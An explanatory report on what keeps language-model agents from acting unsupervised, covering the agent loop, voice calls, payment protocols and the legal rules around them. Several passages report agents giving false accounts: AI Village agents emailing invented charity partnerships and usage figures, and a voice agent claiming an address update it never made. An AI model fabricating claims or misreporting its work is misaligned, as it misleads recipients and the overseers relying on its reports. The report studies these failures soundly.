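# Physical and interactive abilities that limit what language-model agents can do unsupervised

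## What does an agent need to act in the world besides a capable model?

A language-model agent is software that works towards a goal by choosing actions, carrying them out through other programs and reading the results. Its core is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Agents write code, search the web, send email and fill in forms, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. But they also get stuck on things most adults do easily, like phoning a supplier, paying a deposit or putting tins on a shelf. Sometimes the model is bad at the task, and sometimes it could do the task but lacks a phone line, a bank card or the legal standing to sign a contract. These are different kinds of obstacles, and if they go away, it will be for different reasons.

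### The loop that turns text into action

A language model on its own only produces text. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents that run on company computers without permission, distinguishes chatbots, which answer, from agents, which act. Agents differ from chatbots by running the model in a loop.

*Sapien* (2026), which proposes a way to police what agents do, describes how an agent would carry out a simple task: make the bank transfer that I emailed Alice about. A control program, called the harness, sends the model the task and the history so far. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to use a particular tool. A tool is any software or device through which the agent acts or perceives, such as a mailbox, browser, payment card or camera. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model, which either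 makes another call or signals that the task is done.

For the transfer, that might mean a search of the mailbox, a message containing a sum and an account number, a call to the banking tool and a confirmation. The model itself only writes a line of text, which results in a transfer only if somebody has connected a banking tool to the harness.

Connecting models to tools has become routine. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook whose example tools range from a calculator to an entire desktop, covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and services. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot that runs on the same loop as coding agents, with moving about and handling objects as tools. The consequences of physical actions are hard to predict, so the model makes exactly one tool call per turn and gets the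 result before choosing the next.

In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the loop that agents follow in the AI Village, a public project where agents built on several companies' models pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer and internet access. At the start of a session, it receives a prompt with its goal, its tools, the recent chat and its own memory file. It reasons about what to do, takes a single action, such as a click or a chat message, then repeats the cycle. After 40 actions, it has to decide what to write into memory, because a model can work directly with only a limited amount of text at once.

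### What "unsupervised" means

The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent, gives it tools and is responsible for it. An agent runs unsupervised when no person approves each action before it takes effect. This approval happens inside the loop, after the agent calls a tool and before the tool runs. For example, the harness shows the operator a draft email and sends it only if the operator agrees. Reading the records afterwards happens outside the loop, as does watching a live feed, unless the viewer has to approve each action before it happens.

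In late 2025, the AI Village agents were promoting a web game and a web page that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the project's team then discovered that agents running on Anthropic's Claude models had tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing invented claims about partnerships with charities or how widely people had taken up the game. Only dozens arrived, because the other addresses did not exist. The team could use the logs, which anyone could read, to rewrite the agents' instructions for next time, but nobody could unsend the emails. Only a check before sending would have helped the recipients, who had never agreed to deal with an agent.

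Reading the records reveals patterns that an operator approving actions one at a time would miss. The same team went through 109,000 summaries of the models' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so. Approving every action also saves the operator little time, because an agent that takes 40 actions between memory notes would need 40 approvals, many of them for scrolling down a page.

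### Four requirements and one shop

To carry out an action unsupervised, an agent needs skill, access, authority, and reliability. Skill means the model can perform the action, and access means it has the tools to do so. Authority means the people and institutions it deals with accept that it is entitled to act. Reliability means it performs the action correctly often enough, and how often is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.

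Suppose an operator tells an agent to rent and open a small corner shop, and gives it only a browser and an email account. (The example is invented, though companies have put agents in charge of a real shop and a real café.) The agent can draft a decent lease and negotiate the clauses by email, but however well it drafts, it can't sign. A lease binds a person or company as the tenant, and the landlord wants a signature from someone who will owe the rent. The wholesaler takes orders only by phone, so without a phone line the agent can't place an order, even if it knows exactly what to order and how to ask for it.

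| Step | What stops the agent |
|---|---|
| Compare rents and shortlist premises | Nothing |
| Draft the lease and negotiate by email | Nothing |
| Walk round the premises and look for damp | Access: it has no body or camera on site |
| Sign the lease | Authority: the landlord needs a tenant the law can hold to it |
| Open a business bank account | Authority: the bank wants to identify a person |
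| Pay the deposit | Access: it has no card or account |
| Order from a wholesaler who only takes calls | Access: it has no phone line |
| Stock the shelves | Access to hands or a robot, then skill in directing them |
| Price, reorder and keep the books for six months | Reliability |

"Nothing" in the first row slightly overstates what models can do, because choosing a street takes judgement, and models still lag in that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

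Removing one obstacle often reveals another. For example, giving an agent a payment card solves the access problem, but the operator then has to decide how much the agent may spend and find out whether it pays the right person every time.

Separating the four is useful because they change at different speeds. Someone can give an agent a phone line in an afternoon, which lets it call a wholesaler without any change to the model. Skill changes when a developer trains a better model. Authority follows law and custom, which tend to change slowly, although an operator can quickly get around a particular case, for example by signing a lease in person.

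An agent's trouble with an interface can be mistaken for an inability to do the task. One agent in the AI Village, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent most of two weeks failing to list a product in its online store because it kept misclicking buttons. Tekofsky expects that agents with this trouble would do better on tasks that need no mouse, and that an agent which sends email through MCP might struggle to use Gmail's web page. This expectation has not been measured, but it seems right, and it means that any claim about what agents cannot do is a claim about a model with a particular set of tools. It should also worry anyone who relies on an inability argument, the argument that a system is safe to deploy because it cannot do what the harm would require. If the system lacks only a phone line, for example, the argument fails once somebody buys one.

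### How small error rates add up

Opening a shop takes many steps, and each added step is another chance to fail. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step of a task right, independent of the other steps. It will complete a ten-step task without error about 60% of the time (0.95^10) and a 40-step task about 13% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the 40-step task about two-thirds of the time. To complete the ten-step task 95% of the time, it needs to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. This is consistent with METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge that any single step required.

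The 60% rests on the assumption of independence, which real errands break.

An agent that sees an error can try again. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes a loop in which the model can choose a different action after a result that contains an error. If the agent retried every failed step once, at the same odds, each step would succeed 99.75% of the time and the ten-step errand about 97.5% of the time. But retrying works only for mistakes that the agent notices and can undo. It can repeat a web search that returns useless results, but it may not be able to reverse a deposit into the wrong account, and it certainly can't undo a bad lease that has been signed. Retries therefore help much more with the online half of opening a shop than with the rest.

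Failures also cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failures of individual steps may cluster on particular errands in the same way. If each of an errand's ten steps fails 5% of the time, 95% of errands succeed when the failures always fall on the same errands, but only half succeed when no two failures fall on the same errand. The 60% success rate expected from independent failures is therefore near the low end of the possible range. However, retrying doesn't help with the kind of errand that always fails, and an average success rate doesn't show the operator which errands are of that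 kind.

An agent can also carry errors forward. In the AI Village, Kozobarich explains, an agent summarises its memory repeatedly until only the conclusions survive, and later sessions treat them as settled. Heifer International, a charity, sent the agents a polite and probably automated rejection of their benefits checker. The agents recorded it as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling prospective users that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Multiplying the success rates of the steps still gives the right odds of a run without errors, as long as 95% is the success rate of a step when every earlier step went well. It doesn't measure how bad the other runs get, when one misread email can spoil every later pitch.

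Even so, the purely digital tasks that agents complete have become very long. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports METR's November 2026 update, which found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. For everyday work, which is messier than a test, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks worth two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, the task length falls to about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. On either view, the progress is in work done on a computer, and it does not enable agents to provide a signature or do physical work.

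### When a person supplies what is missing

An operator can work around the limits of current robots and laws by using human proxies, people who perform actions that an agent has chosen but cannot perform itself. A proxy may be an employee who follows the agent's instructions as part of a paid job, a volunteer who wants the project to succeed, or a stranger the agent hires online for one errand, who knows nothing about the rest of the plan. In tests, the proxy is often a researcher who carries out the agent's instructions to find out what it would do if it could act itself.

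Someone who only advises an agent is not a proxy, though in practice the two roles overlap. While viewers could still talk to the AI Village agents in chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to a park for a live performance of a story they had written. After the team closed the chat to humans, the agents made $200 from merchandise, recruited 39 participants for an experiment and gained 98 newsletter subscribers. Tekofsky calls these later results almost fully autonomous, but notes that the customers were often the project's own viewers. The later results included no in-person event like the one in the park, which suggests that viewers' advice may have helped the agents organize it, but the goals and most of the models had also changed.

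Human proxies tend to contribute judgment and authority as well as physical labor. An employee who receives an order for 4,000 candles will probably ask whether the agent meant 40, while a hired stranger has much less reason to. A person who signs a lease for an agent also lends it their authority. When an agent succeeds through proxies, it is therefore hard to tell how much credit it deserves, since some of the skill and reliability may have been theirs.

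An agent that can get people to help also needs a workable idea of what to ask them to do. The AI Village agents once had a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks, and were encouraged to think up uses for it. According to Kozobarich, one agent proposed a collective artwork big enough to see from a satellite, and another reduced the idea to a scavenger hunt. All the agents then began adding to it. Within five minutes the plan included time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors, surveys of civic infrastructure and a sequence of events across 24 time zones, and the project collapsed because it had grown too large.

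## Can an agent use the telephone?

An operator can give an agent a phone line. OpenAI's *Telephony and SIP* explains how to connect phone calls to the company's models using SIP, a standard for setting up calls over the internet. The agent opening the corner shop can then ring its wholesaler, but getting the right order depends on how well it handles a live conversation, over poor audio, with a person who may mumble, interrupt or put it on hold.

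### Two designs for a voice agent

The older design, which engineers call a cascade, runs three programs in sequence. Suppose the wholesaler says, "We're out of the small tins, will the large ones do?" A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. After a long enough silence, the system treats the turn as finished and passes the text to a language model, which may call a tool to check the budget before it writes a reply. A speech synthesiser then reads the reply aloud.

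A chain that passes a speech recogniser's transcript to a language model lets the operator use any model, including the strongest, and read exactly what it received and wrote. But the model loses whatever the recogniser leaves out, such as a doubtful tone, and a misheard word looks like any other word in the transcript. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026), in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, a survey of 136 research works, add that splitting speech at silences makes it hard to handle both parties talking at once.

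In the newer design, a single model takes in and produces sound. It can pick up tone, and it can be built to listen while it speaks, which engineers call full duplex. Not all such models do this. ChatGPT's previous voice mode waited for silence before it replied, so it often mistook a brief pause for the end of a question, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. GPT-Live, the full-duplex replacement that OpenAI released in July 2026, decides many times a second whether to talk, listen, wait or interrupt, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*.

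A model that has to keep up with a conversation has little time to reason, so GPT-Live passes harder work to a stronger model and keeps talking while that model works (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*). OpenAI made this setup available to outside developers in September 2026 (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*).

Splitting the work creates a new way to fail, because the person on the line can change a request while the slower model is still working on it. In *Jarvis*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks every plan against the latest state of the conversation before acting on it. They ran 80 scripted conversations three times each, with corrections, cancellations and interruptions at awkward moments. The full system never carried out an outdated plan, but with the check removed it did so in 72 of the 240 runs. On the call to the wholesaler,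 that could mean ordering ten cases after the two sides had settled on six.

### How long the other person has to wait

Linguists put the usual gap between speakers in a conversation at about 200 milliseconds. That is too short to think of an answer after a sentence ends, so people predict where it will end and prepare their reply while the other person is still talking.

A system that starts processing only after the caller has finished will reply later than a person would. The survey by Negi and colleagues cites a tutorial in which a chain produced its first sound after 755 ms. If the chain first waited for an assumed 500 ms of silence to make sure the caller had finished, the caller would hear nothing for 1,255 ms, about six times the human gap. Another system in the survey predicts the end of the turn, as people do, which saves 505 ms on average but uses 28% more speculative computation.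 The same saving here would reduce the wait to 750 ms. To reach 200 ms, the chain would have to do most of its processing before the caller stopped speaking.

Single models also take longer to reply than people do. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) timed three of them on simulated customer-service calls in *τ-Voice*. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports how long three newer models take to produce their first sound. The waits are much longer when the agent has to use tools. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* with recordings of real people.

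| Who replies | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A person | About 200 ms | General estimate |
| A chain, without tools | 755 ms | Negi and colleagues |
| Three single models | 900 to 1,150 ms | Ray and colleagues |
| Three newer speech models | 1,250 to 2,330 ms | *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* |
| The fastest single model, on tasks with tools | 4,250 ms | Lin and colleagues |
| A chain, on tasks with tools | 10,120 ms | Lin and colleagues |

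These clocks may not all start at the same moment, so only the large differences mean much.

Agents can tell callers when they need time to look something up, as people tend to do. The system in *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) says "Let me pull that up" before it runs a tool. This probably makes a four-second wait tolerable, but it works less well for a ten-second wait or the fifth time in one call. The same system also tends to interrupt callers when they hesitate.

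### Noise, accents and interruptions

Ordinary phone audio is worse than what a computer's microphone picks up. The standard encoding that Ray and colleagues used samples sound 8,000 times a second, so it discards everything above 4,000 hertz, including much of the difference between an "s" and an "f". They tested three models, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, on calls from simulated shoppers. On a clean line, the models completed an average of 55% of the tasks. When difficulties were added one at a time, the average fell to 51% with background noise, 47% with interruptions and other turn-taking problems, and 44% with a range of accents. With all of these at once, it fell to 38%.

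Accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 percentage points and that of Google's by only one. A speech synthesiser produced the accents, so the exact numbers may not hold for real speakers. But the wide gap between the two models suggests that difficulty with accents comes from training, which developers can fix, rather than from a limit on what voice agents can do.

The models also had opposite faults in turn-taking. OpenAI's model answered every turn, but it reacted to almost every cough, "mm-hmm" and remark meant for somebody else in the room. Google's left nearly a third of turns unanswered, and xAI's interrupted the customer on 84% of turns. A developer can make a model reply sooner by shortening the pause it waits for, but that gives the wholesaler less time to think.

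In these customer-service tests the agent answers the phone, so they leave out some problems of placing calls. To get past "press 2 for orders", the agent needs a tool that sends keypad tones, and it has to wait for the right option without talking over the recording. On hold, it has to tell music and recorded apologies from a person coming back on the line, perhaps after 20 minutes. If it reaches voicemail, it has to recognise the greeting as a recording, wait for the tone and leave a number, and something has to answer when the wholesaler rings back. Current models seem capable of all this, but a failure at any of these steps can end a call before the conversation starts.

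### Getting names and numbers exactly right

An email address with one wrong letter is useless, whereas a human listener can miss a word in most sentences and still follow. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) isolated this problem with 200 short calls in which an agent had to collect details such as a name, address, date or code and enter them in a database. The simulated person on the line was more helpful than most real people, spelling accurately when asked and correcting mistakes that the agent read back. An agent working in text passed all 200 tasks. Four voice setups got between 14% and 41% of them right in all three conditions: an ordinary line, a noisy one and one with many interruptions.

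Results varied widely by type of detail. Across the systems, 60% of dates survived all three conditions, compared with 25% of codes, 8% of email addresses and 2% of medication names. Dates and phone numbers follow a known format, which rules out most mishearings, whereas a medication's brand name can be almost any string of sounds.

One remedy is to make the agent follow a fixed procedure in which it asks for a detail, spells it or reads it back, corrects it and confirms it. This raised the range to 37–54% and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. Without this procedure, the agents often checked doubtful details but repaired only 24% to 37% of the errors they checked. Many repeated the mistake or invented a new value.

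Errors also add up within a call. When an agent had to collect three details, it got each one right about 75% of the time and all three right in 53% of calls. If the errors were independent, only 42% of calls would have been fully correct, so the failures cluster somewhat, as they do in longer tasks. In a related comparison, checking each entry immediately and trying again after an error raised the share of fully correct calls from 64% to 82%. A shop's order system could check a product code this way, but not a stranger's surname, because it has no list to check the name against.

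Agents also get details wrong when they speak. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of business calls, found a speech synthesiser that repeatedly dropped the "K" from flight number SK915 and the "A" from a code spelled M-E-A-L. In the same test, six chains confirmed the caller's identity in 60% to 89% of calls on a clean line. An agent can therefore have the correct delivery address in text, misstate it to the wholesaler, and send the tins to the wrong street.

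### How many calls end with the job done

Only some tests check whether the agent did what the caller needed. Negi and colleagues found that 13 of 91 evaluations looked at the resulting records or at the actions the agent had carried out. Other checks can miss errors. In one report they audited, a model scored 82.5% for choosing the right tools, but only 33% of its tool calls were exactly right. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to catch an agent that claims to have cancelled a bank card without changing the database, and an agent that cancels it properly but reveals protected information in the process.

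τ-Voice checks the database as well. It uses 278 tasks from an existing test for text agents, in which customers return goods, change flights or sort out a phone plan, so it can measure what an agent loses by speaking. In text, GPT-5 completed 85%. The best voice model completed 51% on a clean line and 38% in realistic conditions. Two raters examined 91 failed calls and blamed the agent for most of them. Very often it had failed to take down a name or email address, so it could not identify the customer and the rest of the task never began. In one call, the agent announced that it had updated a shipping address when it had made no tool call at all.

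These results, from March 2026, already look old. *τ-voice*, by Sierra, the company behind the test, reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. GPT-Live-1, backed by GPT-6 Astra, scores 82% in the public ranking that Wang and colleagues reproduce.

That is close to the 85% for text, but the text score comes from older models, and Astra might do better when typing. GPT-4.1, an older model, allows a fairer comparison because it was tested both ways. It completed 54% of the tasks in text, but only 31% by voice, about two-fifths fewer, when it was connected to a speech recogniser and a synthesiser.

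Good scores on τ-Voice also don't carry over reliably to other calls. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice models on banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and walking directions. The best, the xAI model that had scored 67% on τ-Voice, completed 49% of tasks on a single attempt. The test is harder in ways that resemble real work. For example, the agent has to realise when to look up the company's rules, which aren't in its instructions, and records can change during a call without warning. One system's success rate ranged from 20% to 67% depending on the subject.

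Better engineering around the models can help a lot, though not every time. With one speech model, Wang and colleagues raised the number of completed τ-Voice tasks from 29 to 192 by changing only the software that coordinates talking and background work. The same change took a second model from 29 to 38, and a third from 2 to 33. An operator who uses a different model from the one in a published result may therefore see a much smaller gain.

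Most of these callers are simulated, and Ray and colleagues describe theirs as more patient than real people. Lin and colleagues instead used recordings of real people who hesitated and corrected themselves while asking for tasks that needed several tools. The best system completed 60% of the tasks, and callers who changed their minds mid-sentence remained a common cause of failure.

### Calls to real businesses

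The public can already use Google to make automated calls to businesses. When the feature launched in July 2025, users in most US states could have Google call businesses such as pet groomers and dry cleaners to ask about prices and availability (PYMNTS, *Google Adds AI-Powered Local Business Calling to Search*). Google (2025) has since added calls to shops to check whether a product is in stock. Before the call, the user answers a few questions tailored to the product.

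These calls are much easier than an order to a wholesaler. The agent asks a few known questions, and a wrong answer leads to a wasted trip for the user. Google warns on its help page that its AI responses may include mistakes. A public service like this shows that the access problem is solved and that a large company considers the results good enough to offer, but not how often the answers are right.

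Companies that sell voice agents make stronger claims. Doolpa's *xAI Launches grok-voice-think-fast-1.0* (2026) repeats xAI's statement that its model resolves 70% of phone inquiries at Starlink, a satellite internet provider, with no human involved. How impressive that is depends on what xAI counts as resolved and how many callers had simple questions.

At launch, Google's feature was unavailable in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. The model presumably speaks just as well to groomers in those states as to groomers elsewhere, so the exclusions probably have more to do with rules than with the model's ability.

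### Who an AI may call

The main US rule is a decision that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, announced on February 8, 2024. It applies the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls made with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", to AI-generated voices. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains that callers may still use AI voices, subject to restrictions, as with other artificial voices. The FCC (2024) overstated the decision in its news release, which said that AI-generated voices in robocalls were now illegal.

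The restrictions depend on whom the agent calls and why. Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) explains that a call to a home needs the person's prior consent unless an exception applies, and that the law also restricts calls to mobile and emergency numbers. Consent to sales calls must be in writing, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). The rule still applies if a person controls the artificial voice during the call.

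The shop's agent can probably ring a wholesaler's office landline without consent, because the number is neither residential nor mobile. It may need consent if the wholesaler is one person using a mobile phone. It can't ring everyone in the neighbourhood to announce the opening.

Other rules apply once someone answers. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this duty from August 2026. US federal law generally allows a call to be recorded if one party agrees, but California and some other states require everyone's agreement for confidential calls. These recording rules particularly affect unsupervised agents, because an operator who doesn't listen live may want recordings to check afterwards.

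### What still stops the call

Reliability is now the main limit on routine calls to businesses. An agent can easily get access to a telephone, and the best voice systems complete most tasks on at least one demanding test. But to place an order with a wholesaler, the agent must give an accurate product list and address, and correctly record the price, delivery date and order reference. An agent that gets most of these details right will still spoil many orders, and nobody may notice until the delivery arrives.

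The operator can avoid much of this risk by keeping exact details out of the call. The agent can ask the wholesaler to email a confirmation to an address already on file, then compare it with the order before paying. This works because text agents handle such details far better than voice agents, but a wholesaler who only takes calls may not be willing to put them in writing.

Some calls require authority that an agent may lack, however good its voice is. Private individuals may have to consent before an agent calls them, especially to sell something, and the person who answers may want proof of who is calling. In these cases, the operator may have to get permission first or make the call personally.

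## Can an agent pay and be paid?

Once the wholesaler has taken the order, the agent has to pay. Paying online takes little skill, since the agent only has to type a card number into a form or call a banking tool. But shops, banks and card networks designed their checks for people, and lawmakers also had people in mind when they decided who bears the loss from a bad payment.

### Why online payment assumes a person

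Today's payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation for AP2, a payment protocol for agents that Google launched in 2025. The buyer enters a card number, expiry date and security code, on the assumption that only someone holding the card knows all three. The shop and the bank then score the payment for fraud risk, using signals such as the device, its location and the cardholder's habits. If an agent orders shelves from a data centre at 3 a.m., seconds after opening the page, the order looks much like one placed by a thief's script.

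If the score is doubtful, the bank may ask the cardholder to confirm, often with a one-time code sent to a phone. European law requires this kind of check for many online payments. An operator can forward the codes to the agent, but then a correct code no longer shows that a person approved the payment.

Liability also depends on who authorised the purchase. Broadly, the bank or the shop takes the loss if a thief used the card, and the cardholder pays if the purchase was their own. An agent's purchase fits neither case well, because the cardholder let the agent shop but may never have seen what it bought.

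### Four ways to give an agent money

The most cautious method is to save a card and have a person make the final click to buy. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe built the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) around this arrangement. When someone shopping in ChatGPT is ready to buy, Stripe shows a checkout inside the chat. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI then asks the shop's payment processor for a one-time token, with a maximum amount and an expiry based on what the buyer selected. The shop uses the token to take the payment. The shop can also decline an order from a particular agent, according to the ACP site.

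Decodo, a company that sells web-access services, reviewed dozens of agents and found only three whose documentation described both a working checkout and a pause before payment, according to an article in The Next Web. The count is at best a rough guide, because Decodo has a commercial interest and the article ran in a paid contributor programme.

An operator who doesn't want to approve each purchase can give the agent a virtual card, which is a card number with its own spending cap that sometimes works at only one merchant. The card issuer enforces the cap, so it holds even if the agent reasons badly. Prepaid cards work similarly. Some operators give agents more freedom to spend. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by putting them in charge of businesses, gave an agent $100,000 and a corporate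 credit card to run a shop in San Francisco. The company signed the $7,500-a-month lease itself.

A third method is a signed mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy. The operator signs it cryptographically so that other firms can check who approved it and whether it has been altered. AP2 uses mandates, and the card networks have related schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their requests to a shop, which helps the shop tell approved agents from other bots.

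Finally, an agent can pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. In x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, the agent requests something, such as a page of data, from a website, and the site replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request, and the site delivers after checking the payment. This suits purchases of a few cents, where card fees would exceed the price, but no card issuer can reverse a payment that goes wrong.

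| What the operator provides | What the agent can do alone | What limits a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Saved card with a final click | Find goods and fill the basket | The buyer's last look, and a token for one purchase |
| Virtual or prepaid card | Buy from any shop the card allows | The cap, and any merchant lock |
| Signed mandate | Buy whatever meets the signed conditions | The conditions and the expiry date |
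| Stablecoin wallet | Pay anyone who accepts the token | The balance, and any limit in the wallet's software |

These schemes still overlap in late 2026. xpay's *ACP* lists OpenAI, Stripe and Meta as the protocol's maintainers and dates its stable revision to April 2026. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, started a payments group that month, chaired by members from Visa and Mastercard. Google contributed AP2, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework for recording what a user approved.

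AP2 v0.2, which Google released alongside the donation, added purchases with no person present, but The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that v0.2 is a pre-release. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International were working in September to make agent protocols compatible. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will.

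For a small shop, a capped card is probably still the most practical choice, since any seller that takes cards can accept it. A mandate gives the operator finer control, but it works only if the seller and card provider support it. AP2 also began with cards and left bank transfers for later, which doesn't help when a wholesaler wants a transfer.

### One purchase under a signed mandate

Suppose the operator wants steel shelves for the corner shop and will spend at most $400. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent could buy them while the operator is asleep.

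1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one covering what to buy and the other how to pay. "Open" means that they contain conditions rather than a particular basket. They also include the agent's public key, which other firms will use to check its signature.
2. The operator reads the conditions and approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved. This produces the signed open mandates, which should expire as soon as the task allows.
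3. The agent finds shelves for $380. The shop sends it a signed checkout with the items and the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that exact checkout with its own key. They include a hash of the checkout, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single digit.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the firm that controls access to the card. This firm checks the signatures and the conditions, then returns a payment credential for the purchase.
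6. The agent passes the credential and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the fingerprint matches the checkout it issued and that the goods meet every condition. Its payment processor checks that the credential fits this checkout and takes the money, and the agent receives signed receipts.

Older descriptions use different names for these records. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* explains the 2025 version using the example of someone who wants concert tickets the moment they go on sale. An "intent mandate" records that request, and a "cart mandate" records the tickets the agent finds.

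The design's main strength is that it doesn't rely on the agent being honest or clever. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code, rather than a language model, to do the checking. If text on a seller's web page leads the agent to try to pay $450, the credential provider should refuse. The two kinds of mandate also protect different parties. According to UCP, a shopping standard that works with AP2, the checkout mandate "protects business" and the payment mandate "protects funds".

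AP2's rule against using one approval for several purchases looks weaker. It forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but the rule applies to the agent's own software, which AP2 doesn't trust. A careful credential provider would keep its own list of used mandates.

In a dispute, an investigator can bring together the mandates and receipts, recompute the fingerprints and repeat the checks. If everything matches, the records are evidence of what the operator approved and what each firm saw. How much this helps the operator depends on what went wrong:

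- If the shelves cost $450, the purchase broke a signed condition, and the records help to show which firm should have refused it.
- If the shop delivered different shelves from those in its signed checkout, the records support the operator.
- If the shelves match their description but are too deep for the aisle, the records support the shop, because the operator signed conditions that didn't mention depth.

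The third kind of mistake may well be the most common, since nobody thinks of every condition in advance. *Agents of Commerce* describes the 2025 version, in which the payment processor checks the record to see which party is accountable. That works only if a rule already makes some party accountable for that mistake, and AP2 does not cover how to resolve disputes.

### How well agents choose

Even a purchase that meets every condition can be a poor one. In 2025, researchers mostly at Columbia University had several models shop in a mock online store and randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels. All the models favoured the top row of the page. When a seller's agent made small changes to product descriptions, some products gained a substantial share of the sales. The same year, Microsoft researchers found that agents in a simulated market strongly favoured the first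 offer they received over better later ones. Some models also paid sellers who used manipulative text, while others resisted. All these models are now old, so the size of the effects may have changed a lot, but sellers will have a reason to look for whatever sways new models.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of about $15,500, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's result. Pricing and stock decisions also contribute to this gap, so it doesn't measure only how easily suppliers fool the agent.

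### Trials with real money

Bottleneck Labs gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol a working iPhone app, a bank account with $250, a virtual Visa card with $100, and 24 hours to grow the business. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that bot detectors and login errors kept the agent out of most of the places where it tried to promote the app. The agent then decided to buy users from a testing service for $99.50.

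The agent had trouble paying, mostly because of access problems, even though the operator had deliberately equipped it to pay. It used the bank's software to create a virtual card locked to the testing service, but couldn't retrieve the security code because that part of the bank's system was broken. It then tried the Visa card, found that its session had expired, and logged in again with the wrong email address, which opened an empty wallet. Next it tried a bank transfer through Stripe, but the operator had given it keys for the bank's software and no login for the account. Finally, it emailed the testing service to ask how to pay by transfer. Only the wrong email address was clearly the agent's own mistake.

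The purchase itself was worse, because the agent ordered 50 testers and set up the campaign to reward them for paying for the app, so the business was funding purchases of its own product. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. The testers cost $99.50, which reduced the balance from $350 to $250.50. Bottleneck's headline gives a loss of $447, and the other $347.50 is presumably the cost of running the model.

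A spending cap or a merchant lock wouldn't have stopped this purchase, because it was within budget and came from a real company that sold what it advertised. An operator could have ruled it out with a mandate, but only if they had foreseen that the agent might try to buy its own customers.

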